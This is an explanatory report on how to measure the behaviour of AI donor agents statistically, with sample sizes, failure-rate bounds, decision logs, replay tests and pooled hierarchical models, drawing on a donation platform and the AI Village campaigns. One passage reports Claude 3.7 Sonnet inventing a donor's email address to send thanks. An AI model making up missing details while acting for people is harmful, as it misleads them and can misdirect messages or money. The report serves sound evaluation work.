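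Before starting a trial, a tester should work out how many decisions it needs. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a preference of a given size. Suppose the agent chooses between pairs of equally good appeals, so that an agent with no preference picks the documented one half the time. The number of independent choices needed to detect a true rate of p is about

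n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For a 60% preference, the top is about 1.94 and the bottom is 0.01, which gives 194 choices.

| True preference for documented appeals | Independent choices | Agents needed, at ten choices each and a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 431 |
| 60% | 194 | 107 |
| 70% | 47 | 26 |
| 80% | 20 | 11 |

A single agent making one gift a week would need almost four years to make 194 choices. At 50 dollars each, the gifts would cost 9,700 dollars. The agent's model would probably change several times before the trial ended.

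If an agent favors one side 60% of the time, a test of ten independent choices would detect that preference only about 5% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5%, the tester would have to require at least nine choices on the same side, because an agent with no preference would put eight or more on one side 11% of the time. A ten-gift trial will therefore probably find no significant preference, whether or not the agent has a moderate one.

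### Twenty cases without a failure

Now suppose somebody investigates 20 of an agent's gifts and finds that none went to a false appeal. The donor may conclude that the agent is good at spotting fraud. But if the agent had a true failure rate of 14%, it would still get through 20 independent cases without a failure about 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The simpler interval formula would put the failure rate at exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The agent would need 299 cases with no failures to bring the upper limit on that rate down to 1%.

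Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this kind of bound in 1983. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on it to calculate how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the donor thinks the agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 10% or 5%. Twenty clean cases lower the probability of the 10% rate from 50% to about 25%. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same record lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 47%. Small trials can therefore give some reassurance about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

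An agent can also have a clean record because it saw few false appeals. If only 5% of the appeals were false, an agent that made 20 gifts at random would have a 36% chance of funding no false ones. The donor needs to know how many false appeals the agent saw and turned down, which requires investigating the rejected appeals too.

### Zooidfund and AI Village

Zooidfund's founder runs both of its known donor agents, so even hundreds of gifts made under one person's instructions would be weak evidence of how other people's agents behave. The two agents also discuss their behaviour on public forums, which may make them more alike.

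The founder's changes to those instructions divide the record into even smaller groups. Suppose the ten gifts in the example came from two versions of the agent, and the first gave three of its five gifts to documented appeals while the second gave all five. This would be weak evidence that the new instructions strengthened the preference, because even if the version made no difference, splitting these ten gifts at random into two groups of five would produce a gap this large 44% of the time.

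An agent's gifts also differ in how much evidence it could read before making them. The platform opens evidence files only to agents that have donated at least 10 dollars in the last 30 days. An agent that gives 5 dollars at a time therefore makes its first two gifts without access, and one that gives 1 dollar at a time makes its first ten that way. An agent that gives 5 dollars a month never qualifies, and one that pauses can lose access. Some agents can't read the files even after qualifying, because, as ClawHub warns, many wallet programs can send a donation but can't make the separate one-cent payment for evidence. A count of "ten gifts, eight to documented appeals" may thus combine choices made after reading a hospital letter with choices made after seeing only that a letter existed.

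AI Village provides even fewer decisions about where money should go. Its agents chose a charity together in 2025 and again in 2026, and both times they picked a large, well-documented one. Two out of two gives a Wilson interval of 34% to 100% for how often they would pick such a charity. The 2026 vote was unanimous, but it counts as one decision rather than five because the agents had talked to each other. And because they could choose any charity in the world, nobody knows what share of the options they considered were well documented.

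The fundraising totals of 1,984 dollars in 2025 and 510 dollars in 2026 are equally hard to interpret. The two campaigns had different models, charities and audiences, and people could join the agents' chat only in the first. Conditions also changed within each campaign. Tekofsky reports that newer models replaced three of the four original agents in 2025, starting on the 12th day. The agents first chose a charity before these changes, but the money arrived during them. Late in the 2026 campaign, the organisers added a tool for approving messages to strangers, and according to AI Digest a fault in it lost all of the first day's requests. More models joined near the end. With one total per year, any of these differences, or chance, could explain the gap. The 2026 total came from 17 donors who gave 30 dollars on average, so one more donor giving 500 dollars would have nearly doubled it.

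### What a few cases can establish

A single case can prove that a behavior is possible, but it can't establish how common the behavior is. In the 2025 campaign, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email, wrote the message and then made up an address to send it to. A person had to point out that the address wasn't real. This shows that an agent can invent missing details when it acts for people.

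Kaur makes a similar point about failures that a tester can reproduce. Suppose a check wrongly reports a failure 5% of the time when the agent can't fail in that way. A reported failure multiplies the odds that the agent can fail in that way by up to 20 (1/0.05). A clean run barely changes those odds if the failure is rare, because an agent that can fail in that way would usually have a clean run too. The tester should still reproduce the failure before relying on it, since a fault in the website or the log can look like a mistake by the agent.

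A detailed record can also show how the failure happened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a sensible aim and a working email program, but it never checked whether it had the donors' addresses. A tester could look for a similar failure in donation agents by removing a recipient's payment details and recording whether the agent stops, asks for them or makes them up. The result would matter on zooidfund, which checks the recipient only after the money has been sent.

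Experiments of this kind can then measure how common the failure is. An operator with only ten gifts to study will learn more by reading the ten records closely than by calculating a percentage.

### Keeping a record of what the agent turned down

The easiest improvement is to log rejected options, because the donor needs them to calculate the base rate. The public feed on zooidfund shows completed gifts, but not the appeals the agent rejected or the weeks when it gave nothing. An agent might make eight of its ten gifts to documented appeals and also give nothing in any week when the list had no documented appeals. The feed would show the first pattern but not the second, which is stronger.

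Novikau recommends a simple decision log for any fast-moving work, because organisations quickly forget who decided what and when. An agent's log also has to include what the agent saw at the time. On zooidfund, links to evidence files expire after 15 minutes and authors can delete the files, so they may not be retrievable later. Saving copies creates a privacy problem, because some of the files are real people's medical records. An operator could keep the files encrypted for a limited time and share only a description, such as "hospital letter, two pages, names the patient".

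Sorting thousands of rejected appeals into documented and undocumented ones is slow, so a tester may want a language model to do it. Arawjo found that statistical tests run directly on a model's labels can produce far too many false findings, even when those labels closely match people's. To correct the results, the tester can have people label a random sample and use it to estimate the model's errors. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels for this.

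### Freezing versions and randomising what the agent sees

The operator should keep the model, instructions, memory settings and add-ons fixed for a stated period, such as 50 decisions. But an operator who learns that the agent is vulnerable to a certain kind of fraud should fix the weakness, even if that makes the data less consistent. The operator can then run the old and new versions on the same list each week and let only the new one pay. This gives the donor two decisions to compare for every list without requiring extra donations.

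Randomly changing what a live agent sees can turn part of the deployment into an experiment. A filter like the page-editing software that Cherep and colleagues built for their shopping tests could sit between zooidfund and a donor's agent. In half the weeks, chosen at random, it could remove the free summary of the number and type of evidence files in each appeal. If the agent gives less to documented appeals in those weeks, the summary is affecting its choices.

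A filter on a live site should only hide or reorder true information. If it added a false deadline or an invented hospital letter, real money could go to the wrong person. Hiding a summary that would have led the agent away from a bad appeal can also cause harm, which is a reason to start with small gifts.

This design doesn't require the donor to know the base rate, because the same kinds of appeals appear in both sets of weeks. But it needs four times as many decisions as comparing one group with a known 50%. To detect a difference between 60% with the summary and 50% without it, a tester needs about 388 independent decisions in each group, or 776 in total.

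### A human experiment with 2,405 donor sessions

Experiments on human donors show how large live tests may need to be. For *Screen Set Size and Charitable Giving*, Hilmy, Lim and Riyanto (2026) worked with Bagirata, an Indonesian platform where donors sent money directly to people who had lost income during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between October 2020 and June 2021, they randomly assigned 2,405 donor sessions to screens that showed 3, 8 or 10 people at a time. The platform also chose at random which people appeared.

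Donors who saw eight people per screen made 0.26 more donations per session than those who saw ten. The chance of making any donation didn't differ significantly between the groups, even with about 800 sessions in each. Donors who saw three people asked for new screens about 1.8 more times than those who saw ten, but still saw fewer people in total.

The characteristics of the people on screen had small effects. Breadwinners with a dependent child were 0.7 percentage points more likely to receive a donation, and every extra 50 words in a person's appeal was associated with a 0.5-point increase in that likelihood. If 5% of the people shown received a gift, a tester would need to show about 16,000 people of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.7%. Bagirata could approach this scale because each session showed many people. The first screens alone contained roughly 17,000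 profiles if the three groups were equal in size.

Some of its results still need careful interpretation. Random selection gave people with long and short appeals the same chance of appearing, but it didn't randomise who wrote long ones. Those who wrote more may have had more serious problems to describe, so the result doesn't show that extra words attract money. The sessions were also not fully independent, because the platform couldn't link repeat visits by donors who gave no email address.

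### Replaying live decisions

Unlike Bagirata's donors, an AI agent can be tested again on the same screen. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay, which runs a new model or prompt through a recorded case using the same tool results the original agent received. The tester can then compare the two runs' observations, inferences and decisions at every step. A mock replay of a donation would make no payment and would still work after the appeal had closed.

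The recording has to cover more than the original agent used. If the first agent opened three appeals and the new one asks for a fourth, the tester needs a saved copy of the fourth. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six preconditions for replay, including records of the agent's permissions and a way to recreate its environment. For zooidfund, the tester has to record the agent's wallet balance, whether it needed approval to pay, and how much it had given in the past 30 days, which determines whether it could read evidence.

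With these records, the tester can run each live case with the documents and without them. The study *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* gives a formula for the smallest effect that such a paired test can detect with 80% power (*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used it for coding agents):

smallest detectable effect = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired runs, n is the number of cases, and the two t values come from a standard table. If s is 60 dollars, ten cases can reliably detect only effects of about 60 dollars or more. Detecting a 30-dollar effect, like that of the "by Friday" sentence in the earlier example, takes 34 cases. The changes should also be realistic. Allouah and colleagues chose changes to prices and ratings that were large enough to affect a choice but too small to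 transform the set of products.

Replaying the same few cases over and over has limited value. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty, the variation between repeated runs of one task and the variation between tasks. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average result is

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

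More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose an agent's chance of funding the documented appeal averages 60% across cases, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of the estimated average.

| Live cases | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5 points |

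Running a hundred different cases once each gives a better estimate of how the agent would handle new appeals than running ten cases a hundred times each, and it takes a tenth as many runs. The repeated runs give a very precise answer if the tester only wants to know how the agent handles those ten cases.

### Combining results from several operators

No single donor is likely to make hundreds of gifts, but 50 donors with ten gifts each could together produce useful evidence. Treating all 500 gifts as independent would ignore the correlation between gifts made by the same agent, while analysing each agent separately would leave 50 intervals as wide as the interval for eight out of ten.

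A hierarchical model avoids both problems. It treats each agent's preference as a draw from a wider population and estimates that population's average and spread from the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this approach for tests of language models, particularly when some items have many more observations than others. The model moves its estimates for agents with little data towards the group's average, using the same weighting that an agent should apply to an appeal with little documentation.

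Suppose agents pick documented appeals 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between agents. If one agent picks them 8 times out of 10, the model's estimate of its rate is about 66%. If another picks them 80 times out of 100, the estimate is about 76%. Both agents have an observed rate of 80%, but the donor has much more evidence for the second agent's rate.

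The operators have to agree in advance on what counts as a documented appeal and record the options in the same way, or the model will combine numbers that mean different things. The model should have separate terms for the operator, the agent and the version of its instructions, and should treat replays as repeats of one case. The two agents now on zooidfund could supply the first entries, but the model can't estimate how much operators differ until other people's agents join.
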